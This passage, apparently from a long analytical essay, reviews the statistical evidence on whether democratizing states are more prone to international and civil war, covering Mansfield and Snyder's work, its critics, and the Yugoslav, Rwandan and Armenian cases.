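Countries differ in ways that no model fully captures, such as their location or their history with their neighbors. Mansfield and Snyder therefore ran a version that compares each country only with itself in other years. The pattern is the same but weaker, as the coefficients shrink to 2.090 and -0.396 and the interaction is now significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Many methodologists advise against this technique when the outcome is as rare as war, so the weaker result does not count heavily against the finding.

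They also dropped the years of the two world wars and the Korean War, because some democratizing states took part in those wars in name only. This made the result slightly stronger, with coefficients of 2.979 and -0.585. When they varied the period for measuring regime change from one year to ten, the coefficients for incomplete transitions always had the expected sign and were nearly always significant.

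Mansfield and Snyder also examined whether the danger comes from recent change or just from being a mixed regime. They divided states with no recent transition into autocracies, mixed regimes and democracies. The stable mixed regimes were no more likely than the stable democracies to enter a war, and on one measure they were less likely. This is some of the best evidence for the theory's emphasis on recent change.

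One result is the opposite of what Mansfield and Snyder expected from their theory. When transitions are measured by constraints on the chief executive, complete transitions become more likely to lead to war as power becomes more concentrated. The effect is no longer significant when they compare each country only with itself, so they suspect that it reflects lasting differences between countries.

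### Who starts the wars?

Mansfield and Snyder ran a separate analysis of which states initiate interstate wars. They again counted how many of the three components of the Polity score had changed over periods of one to ten years.

States tend to start wars very soon after a complete transition. With a one-year period, each component that has moved to full democracy makes the odds of starting a war about 3.5 times as high. With a two-year period, the figure falls to about 2.2, and the effect is not significant for longer periods. Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, a year after it restored elections, fits this pattern.

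Incomplete transitions show the reverse pattern, with a significant effect on starting wars only over periods of seven to ten years. Over those periods, each component that has changed raises the odds of starting a war by 59 to 77 percent. The delay fits Mansfield and Snyder's argument that nationalist politics takes time to build, but incomplete transitions have no significant effect over the five-year period used in their main model.

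Mansfield and Snyder also found no detectable effect of institutional strength on which states start wars, so they left the interaction between institutional strength and incomplete transitions out of this analysis. Their evidence that weak institutions make incomplete transitions more dangerous therefore comes from wars that states took part in, whether or not they started them.

Mansfield and Snyder checked whether democratizing states are especially likely to be attacked by looking only at states that fought in interstate wars. Among these, an incomplete transition made no significant difference to whether a state was the attacker or the target. Democratizing states do not end up in wars only because others attack them, but this test does not show that they are unusually likely to be the attacker in a given war.

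In *Incomplete Democratic Transitions and the Outbreak of Military Disputes* (2002), Mansfield and Snyder found a similar result for militarized disputes: incomplete transitions significantly raise the likelihood of a dispute, while complete transitions add little risk. Because there are many more disputes than wars to study, this result is less likely to depend on a handful of cases.

### *Electing to Fight*

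Mansfield and Snyder gave the fullest version of their argument in the book *Electing to Fight* (2005). According to a Cato Institute notice for a discussion with them, they argue in it that incomplete or premature democratization often leads to war. Using data updated since 1995, they report that an incomplete transition with weak institutions carries a higher risk of war than any other combination they examined, on all four measures of regime type. They also tested whether war causes democratization and found that it has very little influence on whether transitions happen or succeed.

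Mansfield and Snyder narrowed their claim about transitions over time but applied it to more kinds of conflict. By 2009, when they answered their critics in *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions*, they said the argument covered both international and civil war. The 2002 regressions are evidence only for the claim about international war.

Those regressions also don't fully support the word "premature," which suggests that a state would be safer if it had strong institutions before it began to democratize. Mansfield and Snyder measure domestic concentration in the year before a possible war, when the transition has already happened. Their data therefore can't distinguish a state that lost strong institutions during the transition from one that never had them.

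## Has the finding held up?

Mansfield and Snyder's claim that democratizing states are more prone to war has held up poorly. Their result for states with weak institutions depends on a few wars fought by the Ottoman Empire, and researchers who measure democratization in other ways mostly fail to reproduce it. The evidence that incomplete transitions lead to disputes short of war is somewhat better, but it comes largely from the Polity index.

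### Speed and reversals

The first critics, Andrew Enterline in 1996 and William Thompson and Richard Tucker in 1997, challenged Mansfield and Snyder's broad 1995 claim that democratizing states in general are prone to war. In *Democratization in Conflict Studies*, Bernhard, Örsün and Bayer (2016) class both replies as objections to how Mansfield and Snyder specified their statistical model. According to Bogaards (2023), in *Refreshing Our Memory of a Classic*, the 1996 exchange was as much about moves toward autocracy as about moves toward democracy.

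*Democratizing for Peace* (Ward and Gleditsch 1998) came close to reversing the claim, finding that countries becoming more democratic cut their overall chance of being in a war by about half. Uneven or very rapid transitions, and reversals, raised the risk again. *War and Peace in Space and Time* (Gleditsch and Ward 2000) also concluded that democratization lowers the risk of war but that uneven transitions can raise it.

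Ward and Gleditsch followed each country's Polity score over rolling ten-year periods and measured how far it moved and how much it varied, rather than sorting states into regime types. They were therefore studying how a country changes, while Mansfield and Snyder focus on the regime it ends up with. Both approaches predict a higher risk of war for a country like Norvania, which jumps nine points in a single year and stops at 1. They disagree about a country that climbs from -8 to 1 at a point a year, which looks fairly safe to Ward and Gleditsch but dangerous to Mansfield and Snyder. They also disagree about a country that goes from -8 to 8 in one year. Mansfield and Snyder would call that a complete transition with little added risk, but Ward and Gleditsch should consider it risky because it is so fast.

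Mansfield and Snyder's standard answer is that such studies count shifts within a single type of regime, and that objection has some merit here. Ward and Gleditsch's measure counts a rise from 7 to 9 as democratization, but a democracy that becomes slightly more democratic has no obvious reason to go to war. Such cases could make democratization look safer than it is for a country just leaving autocracy.

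The finding about rocky transitions is also hard to interpret. Bernhard and colleagues point out that a score that varies a lot may have risen steeply, fallen steeply or swung back and forth, so the measure mixes democratization with its reversal. They tried a version of the measure on pairs of states between 1816 and 2001, using five-year periods. Of the five kinds of conflict they examined, greater variation was significantly associated only with war, and the risk of war was lower. The original test looked at single countries over longer periods, so this was not a repeat of it. Still, the case for slow and steady transitions rests on thinner evidence than policy advisers often assume.

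### How many wars are there?

Mansfield and Snyder's narrower claim of 2002, about incomplete transitions in states with weak institutions, depends on a model with an interaction term. Bear Braumoeller's *Hypothesis Testing and Multiplicative Interaction Terms* (2004) warned political scientists that they often misread such models. In Mansfield and Snyder's main model, the coefficient of 2.683 for an incomplete transition is the effect in a state with a domestic concentration score of zero. Whether that number is statistically significant says little about states that score 3 or 4. For a state with a score of C, the uncertainty about the effect of a transition is:

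√(1.343² + C² × 0.259² + 2C × covariance)

The first two numbers are the published standard errors. The covariance describes how errors in the two coefficients move together. A table of coefficients and standard errors does not include it, so a reader can't tell from the table at which scores the added risk is clearly different from zero.

In 2009, Narang and Nelson counted the observations in Mansfield and Snyder's data in which a state went to war after an incomplete transition while its institutions were weak. They found six, compared with the 6.5 expected if these states had gone to war at the same rate as all others. The states that should be most dangerous according to the theory therefore fought about as often as other states.

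Four of the six observations are of the Ottoman Empire, which Narang and Nelson say was attacked. Chile in 1879 is one of the best illustrations of the theory, but it is the only one of the six that started its war.

A regression on such numbers can show a large effect because it fits a line through all levels of institutional strength, and a few wars close together at the low end can tilt that line. Narang and Nelson tested for this by counting the Ottoman wars of 1911 to 1913 as a single war, and the effect disappeared. Mansfield and Snyder's own check dropped the years of the world wars and the Korean War but kept these Ottoman wars in the sample.

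Counting these three wars as one is defensible. Italy attacked Ottoman Libya in 1911. In October 1912, while the empire was still fighting Italy, Montenegro invaded and the other Balkan states joined in. The victors fought over the captured territory in 1913, and Ottoman forces used the opportunity to retake Edirne from Bulgaria. That last campaign was an Ottoman offensive, so "victim of attack" is a little too simple. But all three wars were part of the breakup of one empire, and a model that treats them as three separate tests of a theory will overstate the certainty of its result.

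Narang and Nelson also find that, on the composite measure of regime change, 63 observations since 1945 combine an incomplete transition with weak institutions, and none of those states went to war. We can check how surprising this is by assuming that each observation is one state in one year and that each year's risk is independent of the others.

| Assumed yearly risk of war | Where the figure comes from | Wars expected in 63 observations | Chance of no war at all |
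|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | Mansfield and Snyder's estimate at a concentration of 3 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 4.4% | Their estimate at a concentration of 4 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 2.4% | Their baseline for states with no transition | 1.5 | 22% |

The true chances of a peaceful run are somewhat higher than this, because the same state can appear several years in a row and wars may have become rarer for all states. Even so, the record since 1945 fits an ordinary risk of war much better than a risk three times as high, though it is too short to rule out a small increase.

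Some incomplete democratizers went to war after 1945. Mansfield and Snyder's own list includes Pakistan in 1965 and 1971 and Iran in 1980. If none of the 63 observations led to war, these cases cannot be among them, either because the states' institutions were not weak enough or because the composite score does not record the right kind of transition. Either explanation is a problem for the part of the theory that blames weak institutions.

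Narang and Nelson also reexamined the historical case studies and found that few involved incomplete democratizers with weak institutions. Germany in 1914 does not qualify, since its half-democratic system was decades old. Neither does Argentina in the 1982 Falklands War, although its military rulers had begun to loosen their control. Because these cases fall outside the category, they cannot make up for the lack of wars within it in the statistical data, but they can still show how nationalist politics leads to war.

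### The reply

Mansfield and Snyder answered in the same issue of the journal. They restated their argument about nationalist politics and applied it to civil war as well as international war.

The wider claim makes the shortage of external wars less damaging, since a country torn apart by nationalist politics would now count as evidence for the theory even if it never fought a neighbor. But it does not support the original finding about external war. Bogaards notes that Mansfield and Snyder systematically examined the link between democratization and civil war only in one 2012 book chapter, and that other scholars have led that research.

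The theory has a reasonable defense on the Ottoman cases, since a transition can also lead to war by provoking a neighbor to attack. The Young Turk revolution of 1908 restored the Ottoman constitution and parliament, and revolts broke out in Albania in March 1909 and continued until the autumn of 1912. The new regime's nationalism and the disorder that followed may well have encouraged the Balkan states to attack. Mansfield and Snyder also classify Serbia, one of the attackers, as an incomplete democratizer.

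However, an empire that loses territory to several neighbors at once fits the rival explanation, that weakness invites attack, at least as well as it fits nationalist outbidding. Even if the theory explains the Ottoman wars perfectly, most of the wars behind the finding would still come from one declining empire with enemies on several sides, which is a poor basis for estimating the risk of war in democratizing states generally.

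Mansfield and Snyder can also object to the category of "weak" states. Their model treats institutional strength as a matter of degree, while counting weak states requires a cut-off, and a different cut-off would include different wars. That objection is fair, but their model also predicts the largest effects at the lowest scores, where the data are thinnest.

Their best answer to the objection that there are too few wars to analyze is their separate study of militarized disputes, which does not depend on a few cases. The problem with that study is how they measured a transition.

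### Seven ways to measure a transition

Bogaards (2010), in *Measures of Democratization*, reviewed the many ways researchers define democratization and re-examined Mansfield and Snyder's results. He concluded that the choice of measure matters a great deal and that this casts further doubt on how robust their claims are. Bernhard, Örsün and Bayer then tested for this problem on a larger scale in the 2016 working paper, published in 2017 as *Democratization in Conflict Research*.

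They compared seven approaches. Some treat democracy as a matter of degree, so that democratizing means moving up a scale. Others treat it as a distinct kind of regime with minimum requirements, so that a country either crosses the line or does not. Mansfield and Snyder's three-way division of the Polity scale is a mixture of the two. Bernhard and colleagues applied much the same division to several other sources:

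- **Reich's dataset**, which classes each regime as a democracy, semi-democracy or dictatorship according to its political competition, participation and civil liberties.
- **The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy**, a ladder of seven steps that runs from no elections at all to competitive elections with universal suffrage.
- **A measure based on Gates and colleagues**, which places regimes in a three-dimensional space according to how they choose their executive, how far they constrain it and how many people vote.

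These sources give similar scores for how democratic a country is. Excluding the comparison between two editions of Polity, their democracy scores correlate at 0.87 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the sources differ on when a country is partway through a transition. The average correlation for incomplete democratization is 0.215, and the correlation between Reich's dataset and the third edition of Polity is only 0.11. Even the third and fourth editions of Polity, which share a method and most of their data, correlate at just 0.71.

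Measures can agree on how democratic a country is but disagree about changes in that level. Suppose that Norvania's ruler appoints the members of the new parliament until 1957, when the country holds its first multiparty legislative election. The incomplete transition dates to 1951 under Polity but to 1957 under the Lexical Index. Norvania would still rank below France and above North Korea in both sources in nearly every year. Yet a war in 1955 would count as a war of a democratizing state under Polity and of a stable dictatorship under the Lexical Index, and the reverse would be true of a war in 1959. Some of the disagreement also comes from the decision by Bernhard and colleagues to count upward steps within the middle of the Lexical Index as incomplete democratization.

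They first repeated Mansfield and Snyder's study of disputes, which covers pairs of states from 1952 to 1985 that share a border or include a major power. They got the same result with Polity but not with the other sources. They then extended the period as far as each source allowed, usually back to 1816, and added other kinds of conflict, including international crises since 1917. The table converts their coefficients for incomplete democratization into multipliers on the odds of conflict. A multiplier above 1 means more conflict, and † marks estimates statistically significant at the 10 percent level or better.

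| Source for regime change | Disputes, 1952–1985 | Disputes, longest period | Crises | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity, third edition | × 1.5 † | × 1.0 | × 1.5 † | × 1.1 |
| Polity, fourth edition | × 1.6 † | × 1.3 † | × 1.1 | × 0.9 |
| Reich | × 0.7 | × 1.2 | × 0.5 † | × 0.5 |
| Lexical Index | × 0.9 | × 1.2 † | × 0.7 † | × 0.4 † |
| Gates and colleagues | × 1.3 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | × 0.8 |

Over the longest period, all five estimates for disputes are at or above 1, so a small increase in disputes is plausible. However, when the data go back to the nineteenth century, the increase holds up in only one of the two editions of Polity. For crises, the direction of the effect depends on the data source. For wars, the only significant estimate suggests that incomplete democratizers fight less.

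The rest of their results give less support to the idea that stopping partway is especially dangerous. Across five sources and five kinds of conflict, a move to full autocracy significantly raised the risk in 18 of 25 tests, while incomplete democratization raised it in seven and lowered it in three. The contrast is sharpest for disputes in which at least one person died in battle. A move to full autocracy multiplied the odds of these disputes by 1.7 to 2.7, a significant increase for all five sources. Complete democratization roughly doubled the odds for four of the five, and incomplete democratization had a significant effect for only two.

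That pattern seems to fit the rival view that any large regime change is destabilizing better than it fits Mansfield and Snyder's theory. They had rejected that view because, in their data, moves toward democracy were significantly more likely to lead to war than moves toward autocracy. The two results don't quite conflict, because autocratization seems to make deadly clashes more likely, but Bernhard and colleagues found no significant effect on full-scale war with any of the five sources.

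When Bernhard and colleagues measured only movement up or down a democracy scale, using V-Dem and two other sources, most results were not statistically significant. But with V-Dem's electoral index, democratization made crises less likely and autocratization made them more likely.

Their study is a limited test of the theory because none of its models includes the strength of a country's institutions. The models test whether incomplete transitions are dangerous on average, but Mansfield and Snyder's model implies almost no added danger for a state with average institutions. A real effect in states with weak institutions could be hidden in an average close to zero. Mansfield and Snyder could therefore accept every number in the table and still maintain their narrower claim, but that claim would rest on the handful of wars that Narang and Nelson counted.

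Wars are also so rare that the estimates for them are very imprecise. With the fourth edition of Polity, the 95 percent confidence interval for wars runs from about a third to about 2.6 times the normal odds. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that incomplete democratization leads to war, but it cannot exclude a doubling of the risk. The finding that pairs of democracies have less conflict appeared with every source and in all but one of the models for the longer periods, so the method can detect a strong pattern.

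### Newer tests and the war over Karabakh

Later research has mostly gone against the theory. Bogaards cites a 2017 article by Liu that objects to "excessive pessimism" about democratization's effect on peace. He also cites a 2021 study by Denison and Wiegand, which found no evidence that incomplete democratization makes states more likely to use military means in territorial disputes. Denison and Wiegand think leaders of new democracies have strong incentives to find peaceful solutions. Their result is hard for Mansfield and Snyder to explain, because nationalist outbidding should be fiercest over territory.

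The overview *Democratization and international conflict during and after the third wave* (2026) treats peace between democracies as close to an empirical law, while acknowledging disputes over its causes and over how to classify regimes. It argues that the current wave of autocratization will not undo that peace everywhere, just as the earlier wave of democratization did not bring peace everywhere. It gives no new estimate of the risk of war during a transition.

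Armenia is the newest case in the debate. In 2018 mass protests known as the Velvet Revolution brought down its government and made Nikol Pashinyan prime minister. Since the end of the Soviet Union, Armenia had been in conflict with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory inside Azerbaijan with an Armenian population. In 2020 Azerbaijan launched a massive attack. *Technological determinism or strategic advantage?*, a comparison of the two Karabakh wars, recounts that after 44 days Armenian forces had to withdraw from the areas around Karabakh and Russian peacekeepers moved in.

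Babayev and Mahmudov argued in 2023 that these events confirm Mansfield and Snyder's theory. In their account, Pashinyan's government turned to nationalism in its struggle with the old elite, and Azerbaijan attacked after a series of provocations. Parts of this account fit the theory well. Armenia's two previous presidents both came from Karabakh and had commanded forces in the first war there, and people close to the old regime still controlled much of the media. Pashinyan lacked those credentials, so he had reason to prove his patriotism. In 2019 he declared in Karabakh that the region was Armenia, and his defense minister spoke of taking new territory if there were another war.

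Their argument relies heavily on how Azerbaijan perceived all this, and a perceived provocation can also be a pretext. Babayev teaches at a university in Baku, Azerbaijan, and Bogaards says the article describes Azerbaijanis as "outraged" fifteen times.

*Armenia's Velvet Revolution and the Breakdown of the Nagorno-Karabakh Peace Process* (Colombo, 2026) argues that Armenia only partly fits the theory. Its institutions were weak, and a small circle around Pashinyan made policy while sidelining experienced diplomats and security officials. But Armenia did not start the war or try to expand, and Colombo concludes that democratization did not cause the war, putting more weight on misperception. Armenian leaders expected their new democratic reputation to discourage an attack, while Azerbaijan saw civil-military friction in Armenia as a sign of weakness. Azerbaijan had also spent years modernizing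 its military and had Turkey's support, and Russia's position was ambiguous.

Azerbaijan took no military action during the instability right after the revolution, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that weakness invites attack. *Armenia and the Monadic Democratic Peace*, a 2020 post on the University of St Andrews's MECACS site, considers whether democratization explains the roughly two years of calm that followed. On that view, Pashinyan was popular enough not to need nationalism. Babayev and Mahmudov would answer that he needed it more as his fight with the old elite went on.

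Armenia is also not an incomplete transition in Mansfield and Snyder's sense. It was already in Polity's mixed range before 2018, so by their definitions the revolution could only count as a complete transition or as no transition. In a dataset like theirs, the war would count as one that a democratizing state took part in but did not start. That makes Armenia more like the Ottoman Empire than Chile. Armenia and the Ottoman Empire had each opened up politically, and each had a stronger or better-prepared neighbor that wanted territory.

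### What survives

The mechanism has held up better than the statistics. Politicians competing for new voters did push Chile toward war in 1879, and later research does not rule out this happening again. But it does remove a reason to think it happens often. The estimate of an 11.3 percent yearly risk for the weakest states depends so heavily on the last years of the Ottoman Empire that it should not be used as a forecast for a country democratizing today.

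A more defensible estimate is that an incomplete transition raises the odds of a militarized dispute by somewhere between 0 and 50 percent. Its effect on war is too uncertain to judge. The evidence that a collapse back into full autocracy leads to deadly disputes is stronger. This shifts some of the concern about attempts to democratize a country from the incomplete transition itself to the possibility that the attempt fails and a new dictatorship takes over.

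## Is the greater danger civil war?

For a state that has moved partway to democracy, civil war is probably a bigger danger than external war. Researchers have many more civil wars to study, and most find that they are disproportionately common in mixed regimes. They disagree about how much the regimes themselves cause the wars, because the Polity index of regime type partly records political violence, and a state that is already collapsing may pass through the middle of the scale.

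### Why the middle might be dangerous

An autocrat prevents rebellion by jailing opponents or buying them off. A democracy gives its opponents a share of power and a fair chance at the next election, so they have less reason to fight. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* (Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the usual argument that mixed regimes do both jobs badly. They let opponents organize and speak but do little about their grievances, and they are often too weak to crush even a minor rebellion. If this is right, a graph of the risk of civil war against the level of democracy should look like an upside-down U.

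Brookings (2017) describes a study by Håvard Hegre, Tanja Ellingsen, Scott Gates and Nils Petter Gleditsch as the first major test of this inverted U. Their 2001 article, *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?*, covers 1816 to 1992. Mixed regimes may be dangerous in themselves, or may only look dangerous because so many of them have just changed, and both explanations predict the same curve. Hegre and his colleagues tried to separate the two, and found that mixed regimes were the most prone to civil war even when they had had time to settle after a regime change.

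This differs from Mansfield and Snyder's result for external war, where stable mixed regimes were no more dangerous than stable democracies. A country that gets stuck halfway may therefore face a lasting risk of civil war, even if its risk of external war soon returns to normal. Recent change still seems to matter, since *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle*, a later article, finds that mixed regimes are most likely to have a civil war early on. The two civil war results are compatible if the risk starts high and then falls to a level still above average.

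### Does the index already count the violence?

*The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (Vreeland 2008) attributes the inverted U largely to how Polity scores countries. Some of Polity's components include a "factional" category for countries where political competition is "intense, hostile, and frequently violent." The coding rules list civil war as a possible sign of extreme factionalism. Countries in this category tend to fall in the middle of the scale.

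Suppose Norvania's parties start using armed gangs against each other in 1955, and by 1957 the fighting is heavy enough to count as a civil war. A coder who sees the gangs scores the country as factional. A researcher who later uses that score will record a civil war in a mixed regime, although the data show only that small-scale violence came before large-scale violence.

Vreeland removed the affected components, which cover how the state regulates political participation and how competitive that participation is. The remaining components mainly describe how a country chooses its chief executive and who can check that person. On this reduced scale, the relationship between mixed regimes and civil war disappeared. That is a serious problem for the original finding, but it does not prove that mixed regimes are safe. The usual explanation for the inverted U is that these regimes let their opponents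 organize without conceding enough to satisfy them, and the components Vreeland removed come closest to measuring this.

In 2010, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to answer him in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, based on their research for a CIA-funded task force. They compared 65 outbreaks of civil war between 1955 and 2003 with 195 peaceful cases from the same regions and years, using data from two years before each outbreak. They sorted regimes into five types using two components of the Polity score instead of the overall score. A partial democracy chooses its chief executive in competitive elections that are not fully free, or has political participation that is not fully open. A partial autocracy either holds competitive elections but tightly controls participation, or allows participation but does not let voters choose the chief executive.

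| Type of regime | Odds of civil war compared with a full autocracy | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | × 7.0 | 2.1 to 23.8 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | × 2.7 | 0.6 to 12.4 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | × 28.5 | 6.9 to 118 |
| Full democracy | × 1.7 | 0.3 to 10.4 |

To test Vreeland's objection, Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and political violence to their full model of instability. If factionalism were only a stand-in for violence, its effect should have shrunk, but it barely changed. They concluded that the danger comes from polarized, winner-take-all politics in a country with partly democratic institutions. Monty Marshall, a member of the team who also directs the Polity project, takes a similar view. *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*,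 which he wrote with Cole, describes factionalism as the most powerful statistical warning sign of serious instability.

This is only a partial answer. Among partial democracies, factionalism multiplies the odds of civil war by nearly eleven. Those without it are not significantly more prone to civil war than full autocracies. Most of the danger in partial democracies is therefore in the factional category, which Vreeland distrusts. A coder who judges that politics has turned hostile may be responding to violence that a count of riots and protests misses.

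Krishnarajan and colleagues ran a better test with different data. They used V-Dem's electoral index for 1946 to 2010 and counted conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year. After controlling for income, population and the time since a country's last conflict, they found the inverted U again. When they examined parts of the index separately, the risk of conflict was highest where people had partial freedom of speech and association. Neither measure includes violence, so Vreeland's objection does not apply here.

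By contrast, countries with cleaner elections had less risk of civil war, except at the lowest scores. When Krishnarajan and colleagues examined seven of the indicators behind the clean elections score, only electoral violence and government intimidation produced an inverted U. So Vreeland was right about measures that record violence, but that problem does not seem to account for the whole pattern.

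Clean elections may also need support from other institutions. *Which institutions matter?* (Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård 2020) finds that freer and fairer elections do not reduce the risk of civil war in countries without a capable parliament or independent courts. The risk falls most clearly in countries that have both, perhaps because the losers of an election can then trust the winner not to abuse power.

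### What happens when a country starts to democratize?

All these studies compare levels of democracy. *Democratization and Civil War* (Cederman, Hug and Krebs, 2010) studies change. Earlier researchers had usually compared a country's democracy score with its score a fixed number of years before, which can miss a transition that is faster or slower than expected. The paper instead uses an algorithm to find the periods in which a country's score is rising or falling, however long they last. The start of a period of democratization strongly raised the risk of civil war, even after accounting for regime type. A move toward autocracy also raised the risk, and did so more suddenly.

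They found an effect of democratization only for wars over control of the government, not for wars over territory. This fits poorly with a theory based on nationalism, because nationalist movements often want a state of their own.

Elections are one way democratization might set off a war. The loser may refuse to accept the result, as Ivory Coast's president, Laurent Gbagbo, did in 2010. Politicians may also appeal to ethnic loyalty because it is an easy way to find voters. In *Elections and Ethnic Civil War* (2012), Cederman, Gleditsch and Hug tested this with national elections between 1960 and 2000. In an otherwise average country, the chance of an ethnic civil war was 0.4 percent a year, rising to 0.7 percent in the year after an election. That increase was barely statistically significant, and elections had no clear effect on other civil wars.

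The second competitive election after a period without any was more dangerous. It raised the risk of an ethnic civil war in the following year to 1.6 percent, four times the usual level. This would mean about one additional war for every 80 such elections. But the effect was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the test with individual ethnic groups instead of countries.

The contrast between types of war is sharper in the results for ethnic groups, where competitive elections multiplied the odds that a group would start a war over territory by about 2.7 but cut the odds of a war for control of the government by almost three-quarters. One possible reason is that a large group can hope to win power by voting, while members of a small group are mainly reminded that they are a permanent minority. These results are close to the reverse of the 2010 result. The two studies measure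 different things, since one covers long periods of change and the other single elections, but together they leave it unclear which kind of civil war democratization encourages.

It is also hard to tell whether regime change causes conflict or results from it. Rulers often offer elections because they fear a revolt, so elections may precede a war that they failed to prevent. José Antonio Cheibub and Jude Hays, cited by Cederman and colleagues, argue that elections can look dangerous for this reason even though they often help to keep the peace. War can also change the regime. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026), a study of conflicts since 1948, found that the outbreak of a conflict causes a large decline in democracy that continues for nearly a decade. The decline appears in civil wars and in a country's first conflict. A democracy that has been through one civil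 war may therefore be a mixed regime by the time a second begins.

### How strong is this evidence?

The evidence that mixed regimes have more civil wars is considerably stronger than the evidence that incomplete transitions lead to external war. Mansfield and Snyder's result for weak states depends on a few wars, whereas Cederman and colleagues analyzed 81 outbreaks of ethnic civil war and 86 of other civil wars over four decades. Mixed regimes have more civil wars than either autocracies or democracies in both the Polity and V-Dem data, while the link between incomplete transitions and conflict abroad depends largely on Polity.

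The most recent review, Basedau (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It examined 66 cross-national statistical studies, concentrating on the past decade, and found that democracy modestly reduces conflict within countries. Durable liberal democracies tend to be peaceful, and mixed regimes are more prone to conflict. But the effect depends on other conditions in the country and on the types of democracy and conflict. Basedau presents this as an optimistic correction to the conventional view that democracy does little to prevent civil conflict.

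The evidence that democratization causes civil war is weaker than the evidence that the two occur together. The studies also define civil war differently. Krishnarajan and colleagues require only 25 battle deaths a year, while Goldstone and colleagues require at least 1,000 deaths in total. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl warn in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War* that small changes in how researchers code wars can change the results. A policymaker could reasonably treat an incomplete transition as a warning sign of civil war, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much risk the transition itself adds.

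### Did elections break up Yugoslavia?

The order of events in Yugoslavia suggests that the trouble started before the elections, although the country looks like a clear case of democratization leading to ethnic war. Its six republics held multiparty elections in 1990, and nationalists did well in most of them. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and there was fighting in both. In 1992 a much worse war began in Bosnia, where about 100,000 people died.

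Yugoslavia's federal state was already failing before its republics held elections in 1990. After its longtime ruler, Josip Broz Tito, died in 1980, the country had a collective presidency with one member from each republic and each of Serbia's two provinces. The members often could not agree, and the republics held much of the real power. The country had heavy foreign debts, and inflation passed 1,000 percent in 1989. The ruling communist party split in January 1990, when the Slovene delegates walked out of its congress, about three months before Slovenia held the first of the republics' elections.

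Serbian nationalism had also become a mass movement by then. Slobodan Milošević took control of Serbia's communist party in 1987 and made his name as the defender of the Serb minority in Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province. His supporters held huge rallies that helped force out the leaders of Serbia's other province, Vojvodina, and of the neighboring republic of Montenegro. In 1989 Serbia took away most of Kosovo's autonomy. Milošević was competing for popular support, as Mansfield and Snyder's theory predicts a threatened elite will, but he did not yet need votes because Serbia was still a one-party state.

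A free press did not create this movement either. Milošević's allies controlled Belgrade's main television station and *Politika*, its best-known newspaper. In March 1991, opposition crowds in Belgrade protested against state television's bias, and the authorities sent tanks into the streets. Serbia had some independent journalists, but they could not reach most of the public. This fits Snyder's argument that a partial monopoly of the press is dangerous, and suggests that Serbia's problem was too little press freedom rather than too much.

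The elections did make a settlement harder. In Croatia, Franjo Tuđman's nationalist party won roughly two-fifths of the vote but a large majority of the seats. A new constitution then ended the status of Serbs, about 12 percent of the population, as one of the republic's constituent nations. Serbs around the town of Knin had already begun an armed revolt, with support from Belgrade. In Bosnia, most voters backed the party of their own ethnic group. Yugoslavia never held a competitive election for its federal government, so politicians had little reason to seek support across the whole country. Each republic's leaders could claim a popular mandate for demands that the others were bound to reject.

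Like Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia had new elections, a free press, a fallen communist regime and a nationalist movement, but it split without a war. Goldstone and colleagues count Yugoslavia's contested break-up in 1991 as a case of instability but leave out Czechoslovakia's in 1993 because its leaders negotiated it peacefully. Within Yugoslavia, Slovenia's elections were among the freest, yet its war lasted ten days and killed fewer than a hundred people. Few Serbs lived in Slovenia, whereas Croatia and Bosnia had large Serb minorities who did not want to live in the new states, and the federal army and the Serbian government were willing to arm them.

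The collapse of the Yugoslav state therefore seems to be the deeper cause. It made the elections possible and left nobody able to guarantee minorities' safety afterward. The elections probably made war more likely in Croatia and Bosnia by giving each side's nationalists a mandate. It is much less clear whether the two republics could have avoided war without elections, because Milošević's campaign and the party's collapse had already begun.

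### How civil wars spread

The war in Bosnia was both civil and international almost from the start. Western governments recognized Bosnia as an independent state in April 1992, so fighting across a former internal border became fighting between states. The Correlates of War project lists an interstate war over Bosnian independence in 1992 as well as the longer civil war. NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and Yugoslavia in 1999, the latter over Kosovo.

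Neighbors can also get involved because refugees or defeated fighters cross the border. Rwanda's ruling party accepted multiparty politics in 1991, during a civil war, and agreed to share power with the rebels in 1993. Extremists opposed to the agreement led the genocide of 1994. After the rebels defeated them, many of the killers fled with more than a million refugees to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and used the refugee camps as bases. Rwanda invaded Zaire in 1996. A second war began in 1998 and drew in the armies of at least six foreign states.

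Goldstone and colleagues find that civil wars cluster geographically. If four or more of a country's neighbors have a major civil or ethnic conflict, its own odds of civil war are about 17 times as high, though the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3 to 83. Some of the clustering may occur because neighbors share problems such as poverty or a collapsing empire, rather than because wars spread across borders.

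Mansfield and Snyder found no such link between a civil war and external war the following year, but their test can miss much of the spread of civil wars across borders. It excludes wars that draw in a neighbor within the same year, as Bosnia's did, and border clashes that kill too few soldiers to qualify as wars. It also covers only whether the state with the civil war goes on to fight abroad. When foreign troops help a government fight rebels, the Correlates of War project generally still classifies the conflict as a civil war, however many countries send soldiers.

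## What happens when outsiders impose the change?

Foreign powers that overthrow a government seldom establish a democracy, and civil war often follows. Much depends on what they do. Some remove only the leader, while others also try to build new institutions. They may act openly, or secretly through coups and rebel groups. They can also support a movement that citizens have started, though they do not control the change it brings.

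Most of the research is about foreign-imposed regime change, in which one government removes another state's effective leader by force or threats but leaves that state formally independent. The term is a little misleading, because replacing one dictator with another counts even if the regime stays the same.

### New leaders and new institutions

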